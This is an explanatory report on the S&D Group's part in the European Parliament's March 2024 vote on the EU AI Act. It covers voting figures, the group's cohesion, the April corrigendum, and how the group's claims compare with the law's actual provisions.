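# The S&amp;D Group and the European Parliament's Final Vote on the EU AI Act, March 2024

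## What did the European Parliament vote on in March 2024, and what was the S&amp;D Group's part in it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a regulation that sets common rules for the supply and use of AI systems in the European Union. The European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Members could no longer rewrite the text, because Parliament's negotiators had settled it three months earlier with the Council, where the national governments sit. One of Parliament's two lead negotiators, the Italian Brando Benifei, belonged to the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (the S&D Group), the main centre-left group in the chamber.

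### The group and its hold on its members

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) are elected by country but sit in the chamber according to political outlook. Under Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023), a political group needs at least 23 members from at least a quarter of the member states, and nobody may belong to two groups at once. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Organisation of the European Parliament*, Parliament funds the groups from its own budget, larger groups receive more of the important posts, and members outside any group fare worse when Parliament allocates speaking time.

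At the time of the vote, the S&D Group had 140 of Parliament's 705 members, about a fifth. That figure comes from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page built on Parliament's roll-call records of how each member voted. Only the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) was larger, with 178. Until the 2019 election, the two groups had always held a majority together. In March 2024 their combined 318 seats fell short of the 353 needed for a majority of all members, so a contested law needed support from other groups. Renew Europe, the liberal group with 102 members, was the obvious partner, and it supplied the other lead negotiator on the AI Act.

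A political group cannot order its members how to vote, because Parliament's rules forbid binding instructions to any MEP. The S&D Group's own rules also protect a member's freedom to vote against the group line. Bressanelli (2022), in *The Political Groups as Organisations*, traced that freedom to a "morality clause" in the 1977 rules of the group's predecessor, which let members depart from the group line for "grave political motives". The group can suspend or expel members who violate its membership rules, and it can reward members with benefits such as committee posts and speaking time. National parties hold the heavier sanction because they decide who appears on the candidate list at the next election.

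Even so, S&D members voted with their group about 94 per cent of the time between 2009 and 2019. Rewards do not seem to explain this. Bressanelli compared members who received more than their share of legislative files with the rest of the group and found almost no difference in loyalty (94.4 against 94.2 per cent). He argues that the group is united because it bargains before it votes. Committee members first try to settle a dispute among themselves. If they fail, it goes to a working group that spans several committees, then to the group's leadership, and finally to a meeting of all its members. He also cites McElroy and Bowler, who suggest that many votes in Parliament are so lopsided that nearly every group looks united. High cohesion on a popular bill is therefore weak evidence of discipline.

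### What the Act contains

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans some practices outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and predictive policing based solely on profiling. It also bars the police from using live remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance from features such as the face), except in listed situations and with prior authorisation. High-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, banking, border control and the courts, are legal but face the strictest duties. They must reduce risks, keep logs of their use and allow for human oversight. Transparency rules require, for instance, that deepfakes be labelled. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, must comply with EU copyright law and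 publish summaries of their training data, and the most powerful models face further duties to test for and limit "systemic" risks. This outline follows the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release of 13 March 2024. Most everyday software, such as spam filters, is classed as minimal-risk and has no new obligations.

### From proposal to mandate

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. It went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must both approve a law.

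A proposal in Parliament goes first to a committee, and the committees disagreed over which should lead on this one. An early edition of Parliament's briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, lists the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) as the provisional lead and Benifei as the only rapporteur. According to Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022), the dispute lasted until 1 December 2021, more than seven months after the proposal. It ended with IMCO sharing the lead with the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). Benifei stayed on for IMCO and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew, joined him for LIBE, so the S&D Group now shared a post it had provisionally held alone.

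A rapporteur drafts the committee's report on a bill, presents it to the full Parliament and leads the team that negotiates with the Council. Rapporteurs can influence the bill's wording and timing, but they have no veto or extra vote. When two committees share a bill, the European Parliament's rules require their rapporteurs to write a single draft. Both committees vote on it together and may use their powers only jointly. Benifei and Tudorache answered to different committees but worked on the same text, and neither could advance it without the other's committee.

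They presented their joint draft in April 2022. It lengthened the Commission's list of high-risk systems, according to *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe on the committee debate that May. Other members responded with more than 3,000 amendments, by the European Commission's count.

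Each group also appoints shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill on its behalf and have a right to join the negotiating team. The S&D Group did not need one in IMCO, where Benifei was rapporteur. In LIBE, where the rapporteur came from Renew, the S&D Group's shadow was Petar Vitanov. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021) lists him alongside eleven shadows from the other groups, including Svenja Hahn, who was Renew's shadow in IMCO.

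Five more committees delivered opinions, which are proposed amendments that the lead committees must vote on but need not accept. Josianne Cutajar of Malta, an S&D member, wrote the transport committee's opinion. EPP members wrote the opinions of the industry and legal affairs committees, a Renew member wrote the environment committee's, and a Green member wrote the culture committee's. The S&D Group's formal influence lay mainly in Benifei's post, with Vitanov in support.

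The IMCO and LIBE committees adopted a draft negotiating position in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release reported. The full Parliament took it up on 14 June 2023, when members could still vote on individual points. The committees' text banned remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, and the EPP tabled amendments to allow its live use in exceptional cases, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Parliament rejected all the amendments, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, and then approved the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

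That vote left Parliament's first reading open. After the result, Tudorache asked the chamber to send the file back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions, and the chamber agreed, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) minutes. The negotiators could return later with a text that the Council had already accepted.

### The deal with the Council

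These closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission are known as trilogues. The first took place that same evening. The last ran for more than 37 hours and ended with a provisional agreement on 8 December 2023.

Both sides had compromised. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release on the deal credits Parliament's team with securing a mandatory assessment of the effects on fundamental rights for high-risk systems and stricter duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Parliament made concessions on biometric identification. The agreed text let the police use live systems to search for victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent a specific terrorist threat, or find people suspected of listed serious crimes. These exceptions closely resemble those Parliament had voted down in June.

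On 2 February 2024 the Council's representative promised by letter to approve Parliament's position. IMCO and LIBE endorsed the agreement on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* called the result overwhelming. The deal could then go to the full Parliament.

### One vote on the whole text

The provisional agreement reached the plenary as Amendment 808, a single amendment to the Commission's proposal that contained the entire negotiated law. Under Rule 59 of the European Parliament's rules, such an agreement takes priority over other amendments and is put to a single vote. An MEP who welcomed the duties on general-purpose models but objected to the police exceptions therefore had to vote for the whole package, vote against it or abstain.

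A political group, or enough individual members, may ask Parliament to vote on amendments instead of holding a single vote, and the chamber then decides whether to do so. Parliament did not vote on amendments in March 2024. The single vote is used because each side has accepted provisions it dislikes in exchange for others, and the Council's promise applied to the text as negotiated. If Parliament had changed an article, the Council would have been free to reconsider the rest. The President would have set a new deadline for amendments if Parliament had rejected the package, and the first reading would have continued with a European election three months away.

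The single vote also limits how much the roll call shows about members' views. A vote in favour shows that a member preferred this law to reopening it, but not that the member supported any particular provision. Members could vote against the Act because they found it too weak or because they found it too burdensome.

At first reading, Parliament needed only a majority of the votes cast, the default under the EU treaties. At second reading, after the Council has adopted its own position, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to amend or reject that position, so absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes against the change. The 523 votes in favour on 13 March would have met either threshold.

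In all, 618 members voted and 87 did not. Compared with June 2023, support had risen by 24 votes and opposition by 18, while abstentions had fallen from 93 to 49. Of the 130 S&D members who took part, 129 voted in favour. If all 129 had voted against the Act, it would still have passed by 394 to 175. Any contribution the group made to the law came earlier, in the drafting and the negotiations.

### What remained to be done

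Parliament adopted its position at first reading with this vote. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states that this position replaces the amendments of June 2023. The Act was not yet law. The EU's lawyer-linguists, who check that a text is correct and consistent in every official language, had not finished their work, so Parliament still had to approve a corrected version through a corrigendum procedure. The Council then had to give formal approval, which it did on 21 May 2024. The presidents of the two institutions signed the Act on 13 June, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

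It entered into force twenty days later, on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules did not yet apply. Under the timetable that members approved in March, the bans would take effect six months after entry into force, the rules for general-purpose models after twelve months, most other provisions after two years, and some of the duties on high-risk systems after three years.

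## How did S&amp;D members vote, and did any dissent?

The S&D Group backed the AI Act almost unanimously on 13 March 2024. Of its 140 members, 129 voted in favour, none voted against and ten did not vote. Maria Grapini of Romania was the only one to abstain. The names appear in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024).

### Grapini and the ten absentees

Grapini's reasons for abstaining are unclear. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) contains no speech or written statement by her in the debate on the Act, held the day before the vote. Members can also explain a vote afterwards, and Parliament's file on the Act lists explanations of vote for 13 March, so she may have given her reasons there. She was the only Romanian member to abstain. Of the 27 who took part, 25 voted in favour and one voted against, according to HowTheyVote.eu.

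She does not seem to have voted by mistake, since no S&D member corrected a vote on the AI Act. Members who make a mistake or regret a vote can notify Parliament, which publishes corrections received in the two weeks after the session but leaves the result unchanged. The only two corrections came from Dorien Rookmaker, a conservative, who changed from in favour to against, and Monika Hohlmeier of the EPP, who changed from in favour to abstention.

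The ten absences are not evidence of dissent. The roll call does not record why members were absent, and they may have been ill, travelling or busy elsewhere. The 130 S&D members who voted on the AI Act also voted on the next item, a bill steered by their colleague Laura Ballarín Cereza, which passed by 605 votes to 7. The ten absentees missed that vote too, which a boycott of the AI Act would not explain. At least one of them, Josianne Cutajar, supported the Act. She had written the transport committee's opinion, and in a written statement she called the Act's adoption "a historic day for European policymaking". The group's absence rate of 7 per cent was also the lowest of any group, compared with 12 per cent across Parliament.

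### How united the group was

Political scientists often measure unity with the agreement index of Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland. The index is the number of votes for a group's most common choice (for, against or abstain), minus half the group's other votes, all divided by the group's total votes, including abstentions. It is 1 when everyone makes the same choice and 0 when a group divides equally among the three. S&D's score is (129 − ½ × 1) ÷ 130, or about 0.99. The table shows the other groups' scores, calculated from HowTheyVote.eu's figures.

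| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Agreement index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| S&D | 129 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| European People's Party (EPP) | 153 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0.86 |
| Renew Europe | 80 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 0.85 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 41 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 0.66 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 | 0.59 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38 | 8 | 13 | 9 | 0.47 |
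| Members outside any group | 20 | 7 | 9 | 13 | – |
| **Parliament** | **523** | **46** | **49** | **87** | **0.77** |

S&D was the most united group, but the index counts an abstention the same as a vote against, so S&D would still have scored 0.99 if Grapini had opposed the Act instead of abstaining. The Greens and Renew have nearly the same score, although all six Green dissenters voted against and most of Renew's only abstained. The index also leaves out members who did not vote and the doubts of those who voted in favour.

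The Act's popularity also explains part of the score, since Parliament as a whole reached 0.77, higher than three of its seven groups. The gap between S&D and the EPP is small too, with five EPP members breaking with their group's majority, compared with one in S&D.

The vote immediately before the AI Act, on the European Media Freedom Act, suggests that the group's unity was not automatic. That act was also a provisional agreement with the Council, but five S&D members abstained. One of them, Biljana Borzan, later corrected her vote to one in favour. All five voted for the AI Act.

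### Whether the group's votes decided the result

The Act would have passed without S&D's support. If the group's 129 supporters had stayed away, the result would have been 394 to 46. If they, Grapini and the ten absentees had all voted against the Act, it would still have passed by 394 to 186. The 394 votes also exceed the 353 that make up a majority of all members.

To defeat the Act, 239 of its supporters would have had to vote against it. S&D, Renew and the Greens, which had opposed the EPP over police use of facial recognition in June 2023, cast 267 votes for the negotiated deal. If all of them had changed sides, it would have failed by 256 to 313. S&D and Renew together cast only 209 votes for it, and S&D and the Greens would also have been too few to defeat it.

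This arithmetic holds everyone else's vote fixed, so it measures only the effect of S&D's votes on the day. A revolt by a lead negotiator's own group might have led other members to join, or kept the deal from reaching the chamber.

### Objections in other groups

Much of the opposition on the left was over biometric surveillance. Kateřina Konečná, speaking for The Left, said the text permitted such surveillance and put the profits of the richest above safety. Her colleague Cornelia Ernst welcomed better protection for workers, but argued that a long list of exceptions had hollowed out Parliament's ban on live facial recognition. She also objected that the Act did not ban AI systems used in migration and border control. Both voted against the Act, as did Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan member outside any group, who doubted that governments would use the exceptions in good faith and cited Spain's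 use of the Pegasus spyware against Catalans.

Four of the six Green votes against came from members of the Pirate Party, which campaigns on digital rights. In *Pirates*, a press release issued on the day of the vote, Patrick Breyer said Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance and had ended up legitimising it. Marcel Kolaja, who wrote the culture committee's opinion on the Act, valued the rules he had negotiated for software that monitors students during online exams, but concluded that the negatives outweighed the positives.

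Another Green, Sergey Lagodinsky, voted for the law, telling the chamber that it was weaker than Parliament had wanted but much better than no regulation. In Kolaja's view, the police exceptions gave governments a legal basis for surveillance that the Act should have prohibited. Lagodinsky regretted that the Act did not completely ban facial recognition, but argued that it still made indiscriminate mass surveillance impossible.

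Svenja Hahn, who had negotiated the Act for the liberal Renew group, abstained. She warned that large technology companies could bear bureaucracy and unclear rules more easily than small firms. She also regretted that Parliament had not won a ban on real-time biometric surveillance, though she thought it had improved the Commission's proposal. Six of the seven Renew members who abstained were German.

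Members of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party in the Identity and Democracy group, also abstained. In *AI* (2024), a letter to voters, AfD member Christine Anderson pointed to the technology's complexity and the danger that governments, as well as criminals and companies, would misuse it. German members cast 19 of Parliament's 49 abstentions, but none of them belonged to S&D.

### Reservations within S&D

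Eleven S&D members spoke in the debate or added written statements, and all supported the Act. Their reservations mostly concerned what should follow it. Cutajar wrote that the next Parliament would have much more to do, including laws on civil liability (who pays when an AI system causes harm) and on AI in the workplace. Benifei also expected a directive on AI at work. Ibán García Del Blanco of Spain raised labour market reform and asked how Europe would compete as one economy instead of 27.

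Others doubted that regulation would be enough. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri of Finland, who had followed the Act for the group in the industry committee, called for more support for European AI companies and for competitive European language models. Juan Fernando López Aguilar of Spain hoped that the Commission's new AI Office would be a first step towards an agency that could penalise the largest technology companies. Carlos Zorrinho of Portugal warned that the regulation was designed for an open and democratic society, and that without one it would quickly be crushed and manipulated.

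Petar Vitanov, the group's shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee, came closest to criticising the text. He conceded that the law probably had shortcomings but denied that they were due to a lack of effort by Parliament. He called the EU's legislative procedures too opaque and blamed the Council for this. He gave his remaining speaking time to Hahn, who criticised the Act in her speech.

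No S&D speaker objected to the police exceptions for facial recognition, although Green members who voted for the Act said they regretted them. Other S&D members may have been unhappy with the exceptions but had little chance to say so, because a group can choose which of its members to give speaking time.

### The votes of June 2023

Nine months earlier, S&D had opposed such exceptions. The group's statement on the vote of 14 June 2023, *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, listed a ban on real-time facial recognition in public spaces among its key priorities. In the debate the day before, Vitanov argued that people who wanted to hide from such systems would succeed and innocent people would suffer the consequences, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*.

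The dispute was also about whether the EPP had kept a bargain. In committee, the EPP had failed to get live biometric identification permitted, but it had secured the use of remote biometric identification after the event, with a court's authorisation. In the full Parliament, it again proposed exceptions for live use. The European Conservative reported that an agreement not to table new amendments had broken down, and that Vitanov accused the EPP of backtracking. Euronews (2023) reported that Benifei accused the EPP of trying to "politicise" the issue.

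S&D's votes could decide the outcome then. One EPP amendment would have added a recital (an explanatory paragraph in a law's preamble) stating that the benefits of live biometric identification could sometimes outweigh its risks. Euronews reported that it failed by 233 votes to 327. It would have passed if 48 opponents had changed sides, and S&D had about three times that many members.

These totals do not show how each S&D member voted, but they make a large revolt unlikely. S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left all opposed the EPP on this issue. Based on their sizes in March 2024, they had 351 members between them. About 88 per cent of Parliament took part in the final vote in June, and at that rate the four groups would have cast about 309 votes, fewer than the 327 cast against the recital. Some of those 327 votes may have come from the right, where the AfD's Markus Buchheit compared live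 facial recognition to surveillance by the Chinese Communist Party, so a few S&D members could still have defected.

A different amendment, which would have banned automated surveillance of how people behave in public, may have divided the four groups. Parliament rejected it by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023). The votes in favour were about 30 fewer than the four groups would have cast at average turnout, so some of their members probably withheld support. It is unclear from the total whether those members belonged to S&D.

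Members also had more opportunities to disagree in June. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 votes on parts of the text before the vote on the whole, ten of them on Article 5, which contains the bans. Unlike in March, an S&D member who disliked one provision could vote against it without opposing the Act, so more dissenting votes in June would not show that the group was less committed to the law then.

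## Why did the adopted text need a corrigendum, and what did it change?

The EU's lawyer-linguists and translators were still working on the AI Act when Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024. A corrigendum supplied the finished version in April. Parliament approved the corrigendum without a vote, so the March roll call is the only record of how S&D members voted on the negotiated law.

### Why Parliament voted on an unfinished text

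National governments' ambassadors did not approve the full text of the December deal until 2 February 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). That left less than six weeks to check and translate a law with 113 articles and 13 annexes before the March vote. Two days before the vote, Agence Europe reported that members would vote on a provisional version that the EU's legal linguists had neither translated nor validated.

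The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2024) reproduces the text Parliament adopted. According to a footnote, the text had not yet undergone "legal-linguistic finalisation". It also contains blanks, including one for the number of a directive on platform work that Parliament had yet to adopt.

The check involves more than proofreading because an EU law has equally authentic versions in 24 official languages. A court cannot simply rely on the English text when another version differs.

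The European election of 6–9 June set the deadline. Parliament held its last session before the election on 22–25 April. Bills Parliament has not voted on by then lapse unless the new Parliament's leaders decide to resume them, and newly elected members might have wanted to change a deal they had not negotiated. A position Parliament has already adopted survives the election.

The corrections could have waited until after the election, as they did for a law on low-carbon investment benchmarks. Parliament voted on that law in March 2019 but did not complete the corrigendum procedure until October, when a new Parliament was sitting. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading and Corrigendum procedure* (2019) gives both dates.

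The AI Act's corrigendum was therefore a planned step, not a response to a mistake found after the vote. In a March timeline, the Future of Privacy Forum had already listed it for April. Many other laws took the same route that year. The Council of the EU's *Proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure expected to undergo the Corrigendum Procedure* (2024) lists 25 others, including the platform work directive, and the Council later issued a second list.

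### How Rule 241 works

Parliament introduced a rule on corrigenda in 2007, following a report by Richard Corbett, a British member of the Socialist group that preceded S&D. According to Parltrack, a database of Parliament's procedures, the rule was meant to address errors caused by time pressure and by the number of institutions and languages involved.

By 2024 this was Rule 241 of the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023). If Parliament has agreed the text with other institutions, its President must first seek their agreement to the corrections. The President then refers a draft corrigendum to the committee responsible, which submits it to Parliament if the committee agrees that there is an error and that the proposed correction is appropriate.

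Parliament announces the corrigendum at its next session. It counts as approved unless a political group or at least one-twentieth of all members (the "low threshold", 36 of 705 in 2024) ask for a vote within 24 hours.

If Parliament votes on the corrigendum and rejects it, the text goes back to the committee, which can propose an amended version or close the procedure. Rule 241 does not provide for a new vote on the law itself, so members who forced a vote in April could have blocked the corrections but could not have used the rule to withdraw the approval that Parliament gave in March.

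### Approval without a vote

Parliament published the corrigendum on 16 April 2024, and both lead committees had to examine it. The internal market committee announced that both would do so on 18 April, and Legal AIR's *EP corrigendum on the AI Act* (2024), a law firm's update, reported that they did.

The corrigendum then went to the April session. Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024) reports that members raised no objections and so approved it by default on 24 April. Given the 24-hour period, the announcement must have come on 22 or 23 April. *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2024), a newsletter from the German internet industry association eco, also reported that nobody had requested a vote.

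The Act's opponents could have requested a vote on the corrections. The Left, most of whose voting members had opposed the Act in March, could have done so as a group. The 46 members who had voted against the Act were also more than the 36 needed to make a request. They had little to gain from a vote on corrections, so their silence does not mean that they had come to support the Act.

The April approval reveals nothing new about S&D members' positions because Parliament recorded no names. Maria Grapini could neither confirm nor reverse her abstention, and the ten members who had missed the March vote could not put a position on record. Even a roll call would have been a poor test of their views on the law, since a member could oppose it and still accept the corrections, or support it and object to a correction.

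### What changed

The corrigendum replaced the whole text of the law instead of listing individual corrections, so finding the changes means comparing two long documents. Readers can compare the March text with the version of 14 May 2024, which the Council used for its final approval and which includes the April corrections and some last adjustments. The Swiss data law website datenrecht.ch (2024) described the latest changes as limited to footnotes, lower case in chapter headings and a few typos.

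Several differences appear in the opening recitals:

- **An outdated reference.** Recital 11 states that the Act does not affect the liability of online intermediaries, such as companies that host other people's content. The March text referred to the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. The May text refers to the Digital Services Act of 2022, which had taken over those liability rules.
- **A blank and the numbering after it.** Recital 9 mentioned the platform work directive with a gap for its number and a footnote to complete later. The May text names the directive without a number and drops the footnote, so the footnotes that follow move up by one.
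- **An unclear sentence.** In March, recital 1 spoke of ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights "against the harmful effects of AI systems". The May text inserts "to protect" before "against", which makes protection from those effects a separate aim.
- **An unclear pronoun.** Recital 12 concerns the definition of an AI system. Where the March text had "it should be based on", the May text has "the definition should be based on".

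None of these changes alters what the Act bans or requires. The new reference in recital 11 is the closest to a substantive change, but the Digital Services Act already provided that references to the old liability rules should be read as references to its own rules.

Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so changes to the articles would matter more. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a news item for compliance professionals, says the corrigendum corrected language, numbering and references. Neither the news item nor datenrecht.ch reported a change of substance, so the corrigendum probably left the content of the deal intact. However, these brief descriptions are weaker evidence than comparing every article.

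The Act's preamble cites Parliament's position of 13 March but not the April approval. Parliament's record of the March resolution no longer includes the text that members voted on and instead refers readers to the final regulation. A reader of that record could easily assume that members voted on the final text in March.

### The case for and against voting first

The main argument for voting in March is that waiting was risky. The finished text appeared on 16 April, six days before Parliament's last session began. Parliament could in principle have held its only vote at that session, but a ten-day delay in checking the text would have left the decision to the next Parliament. Because Parliament had already voted in March, a similar delay would only have postponed the corrections.

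The procedure also protects the compromise. If Parliament had waited for the finished text, governments and political groups would have had several more weeks to seek changes. After the March vote, Rule 241 allowed Parliament only to correct errors, and the other institutions had to agree to each correction.

The drawback is that members approve a law before its final wording exists. In March, those who did not read English easily had to rely on colleagues, staff and summaries. The final wording became available eight days before Parliament approved it, in a document that did not mark what had changed. Rule 241 also lets the committee responsible decide what counts as an error, and here the committees were the ones that had negotiated the deal. That decision can matter because a single missing "not" may reverse a rule.

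For the AI Act, the benefits seem to outweigh this drawback. The two lead committees had voted on the negotiated text in February, so its content was no surprise, and the known corrections were minor. The lack of translations is harder to defend, because it put some members at a disadvantage when they cast their only recorded vote on the deal.

### From approval to entry into force

The remaining steps took longer than observers expected. In April, Agence Europe thought the law would probably come into force at the end of May. The Future of Privacy Forum expected publication in May and the first bans to take effect in December.

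The Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2024), a note of 14 May, put the Act forward for adoption without debate. Ministers adopted it on 21 May at a meeting on transport, telecommunications and energy, according to the Council's *Voting result* (2024). The Act was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The law's deadlines ran from the date it entered into force, so the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 instead of in December 2024. The March text set the deadlines in months, which the published law replaced with fixed dates.

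### Errors in the published law

The lawyer-linguists missed some errors. In 2025 and 2026 the Council circulated four sets of corrections to the published regulation, none of which concerned the English version. It used its own procedure for obvious errors in particular languages, which gave national governments three or eight days to comment. It also sent the corrections to Parliament.

The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2025) of 17 September 2025 covered nine languages, and a second *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2025) of 12 December covered Dutch and Slovenian. The Council's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) of 16 March covered the Czech text, and another *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) of 17 April covered the Spanish and Dutch texts. The table gives examples.

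| Circulated | Language | Provision | Published text | Corrected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | German | Article 3(40), biometric categorisation systems | Covers systems that are a necessary side feature of another commercial service | Covers systems unless they are such a feature |
| September 2025 | Swedish | Article 3(3), providers | Includes those who "have" an AI system and market it | Includes those who have an AI system developed and market it |
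| December 2025 | Dutch | Recital 19, publicly accessible spaces | Includes online spaces | Excludes online spaces |
| March 2026 | Czech | Article 19(1), logs of high-risk systems | Users must keep them | Providers must keep them |
| April 2026 | Dutch | Article 73, reports of serious incidents | Two paragraphs numbered 11 | Paragraphs numbered 10 and 11 |

Some of these errors reversed the meaning of a provision. The German definition turned an exception into a condition, which affects the Act's ban on using biometric data to infer characteristics such as political opinions or sexual orientation. That ban had applied for more than seven months when the Council circulated the correction. The Dutch recital concerned the places where the limits on live facial recognition apply. Its mistake was easier to spot because the sentence said online spaces were included because they are not physical.

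Other corrections changed the Spanish word for deepfakes and the Hungarian term for serious incidents. The Council also corrected how the Irish, Slovak and Swedish versions print the threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

These errors weaken the argument that Parliament should have waited for the finished text in April 2024. They remained after the check, so members voting on the checked versions would probably have approved them too. A longer check might have caught more of them, but there was little time for one before the election.

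All four sets of corrections were meant to make individual language versions match the law that Parliament and the Council had agreed. The Digital Omnibus of 2026, by contrast, changed the law itself and needed both institutions' approval.

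## What did the S&amp;D Group claim to have achieved, and does the law bear it out?

The S&D Group presented the AI Act as its own victory on 13 March 2024, before Parliament had voted. Most of the protections it listed are in the law, but several are much narrower than the group suggested. Parliament's negotiators won most of these protections together. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed some of them until at least December 2027.

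### What the group said

The S&D Group said in its press release *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds* that the law would protect people's rights however the technology evolved. Benifei said AI systems would no longer be able to predict whether a person might commit a crime, deduce someone's ethnic, religious or political affiliation from biometric data, or recognise emotions at work or in education. He also said that workers and unions would have to be told about the use of AI on them, and that all AI-generated content would be clearly marked as such.

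He also promised citizens a right to an explanation and access to collective redress, meaning lawsuits on behalf of many people. Deployers, the companies and authorities that use AI systems, would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. He said S&D had defended those rights "without making any concessions" and added, "We delivered what we promised!" Vitanov said the group should be proud of having safeguarded fundamental rights under immense pressure from industry, lobbyists and some national governments.

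Matjaž Nemec, a Slovenian S&D member, similarly called the law largely a success of the S&D Group in a written statement included in the European Parliament's record of the debate. Parts of his statement follow the press release almost word for word, so it is weak as separate evidence. He added that the law banned any kind of social scoring, but the Act bans scoring people on their behaviour or personality only if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context.

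### The three bans

Benifei's claim about crime prediction was the most overstated of the three. Article 5 bans assessments of a person's risk of offending only when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human judgement about someone's involvement in a crime, if that judgement already rests on objective and verifiable facts. They may also use systems that combine profiling with other evidence, though the Act classes these as high-risk. Parliament's text of June 2023 contained a broader ban, without the word "solely", that also covered groups of people and predictions based on location or past criminal behaviour.

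His description of biometric categorisation is closer to the law. The ban covers attempts to infer a person's race, political opinions or religious beliefs from biometric data. It also covers trade union membership and sexual orientation, which he did not mention. It does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The Act's preamble gives sorting images by hair or eye colour as an example of what is allowed.

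The Act does also ban emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, such systems are generally legal but classified as high-risk. Patrick Breyer of the Pirate Party objected in the debate that officials could still use facial analysis to accuse people of lying.

### Information, labels and remedies

Under Article 26, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system on them. The duty covers only high-risk systems, although national law may give workers more protection. Benifei said in his speech that unions would be "involved", but the Act gives them only a right to information.

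The claim that all AI-generated content will be "clearly indicated" is too broad. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form, which a viewer may never notice. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. People must disclose deepfakes, though the rules are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical works. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Benifei was more precise in the chamber, where he described an invisible watermark that would let devices recognise deepfakes.

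Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

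Article 110 provides for collective redress by adding the AI Act to the laws that consumer organisations and other approved bodies can enforce on behalf of consumers. Citizens cannot start such a case themselves. Because the procedure protects people as consumers, it probably offers little to a worker challenging an employer's software or an asylum seeker challenging a border authority's.

The Act requires fundamental rights impact assessments from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to select job applicants does not need one. Parliament's June 2023 text would have required an assessment from almost every deployer of a listed high-risk system.

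The duties towards workers, the right to an explanation and the impact assessments all apply only if a system is high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider's own assessment can therefore remove a system from the rules S&D advertised, unless the system profiles people. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and groups including ARTICLE 19, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International, describes this exemption as a huge victory for industry lobbyists in the original negotiations.

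### Whether S&D delivered what it had promised

The S&D Group set out its priorities in June 2023, when Parliament adopted its negotiating position, and some of them survived in the final law. The group said it had successfully pushed for the Act to cover systems like ChatGPT, and the law does regulate the models behind them. Impact assessments also survived, in the narrower form.

Two of the group's other priorities did not make it into the final law. The group had wanted employers to seek an agreement with trade unions before introducing AI, and Benifei had welcomed mandatory consultation. The law's duty to inform does not require employers to negotiate with unions or even ask for their opinion. The group had also listed a ban on emotion recognition in law enforcement and border management, but the law bans it in neither area.

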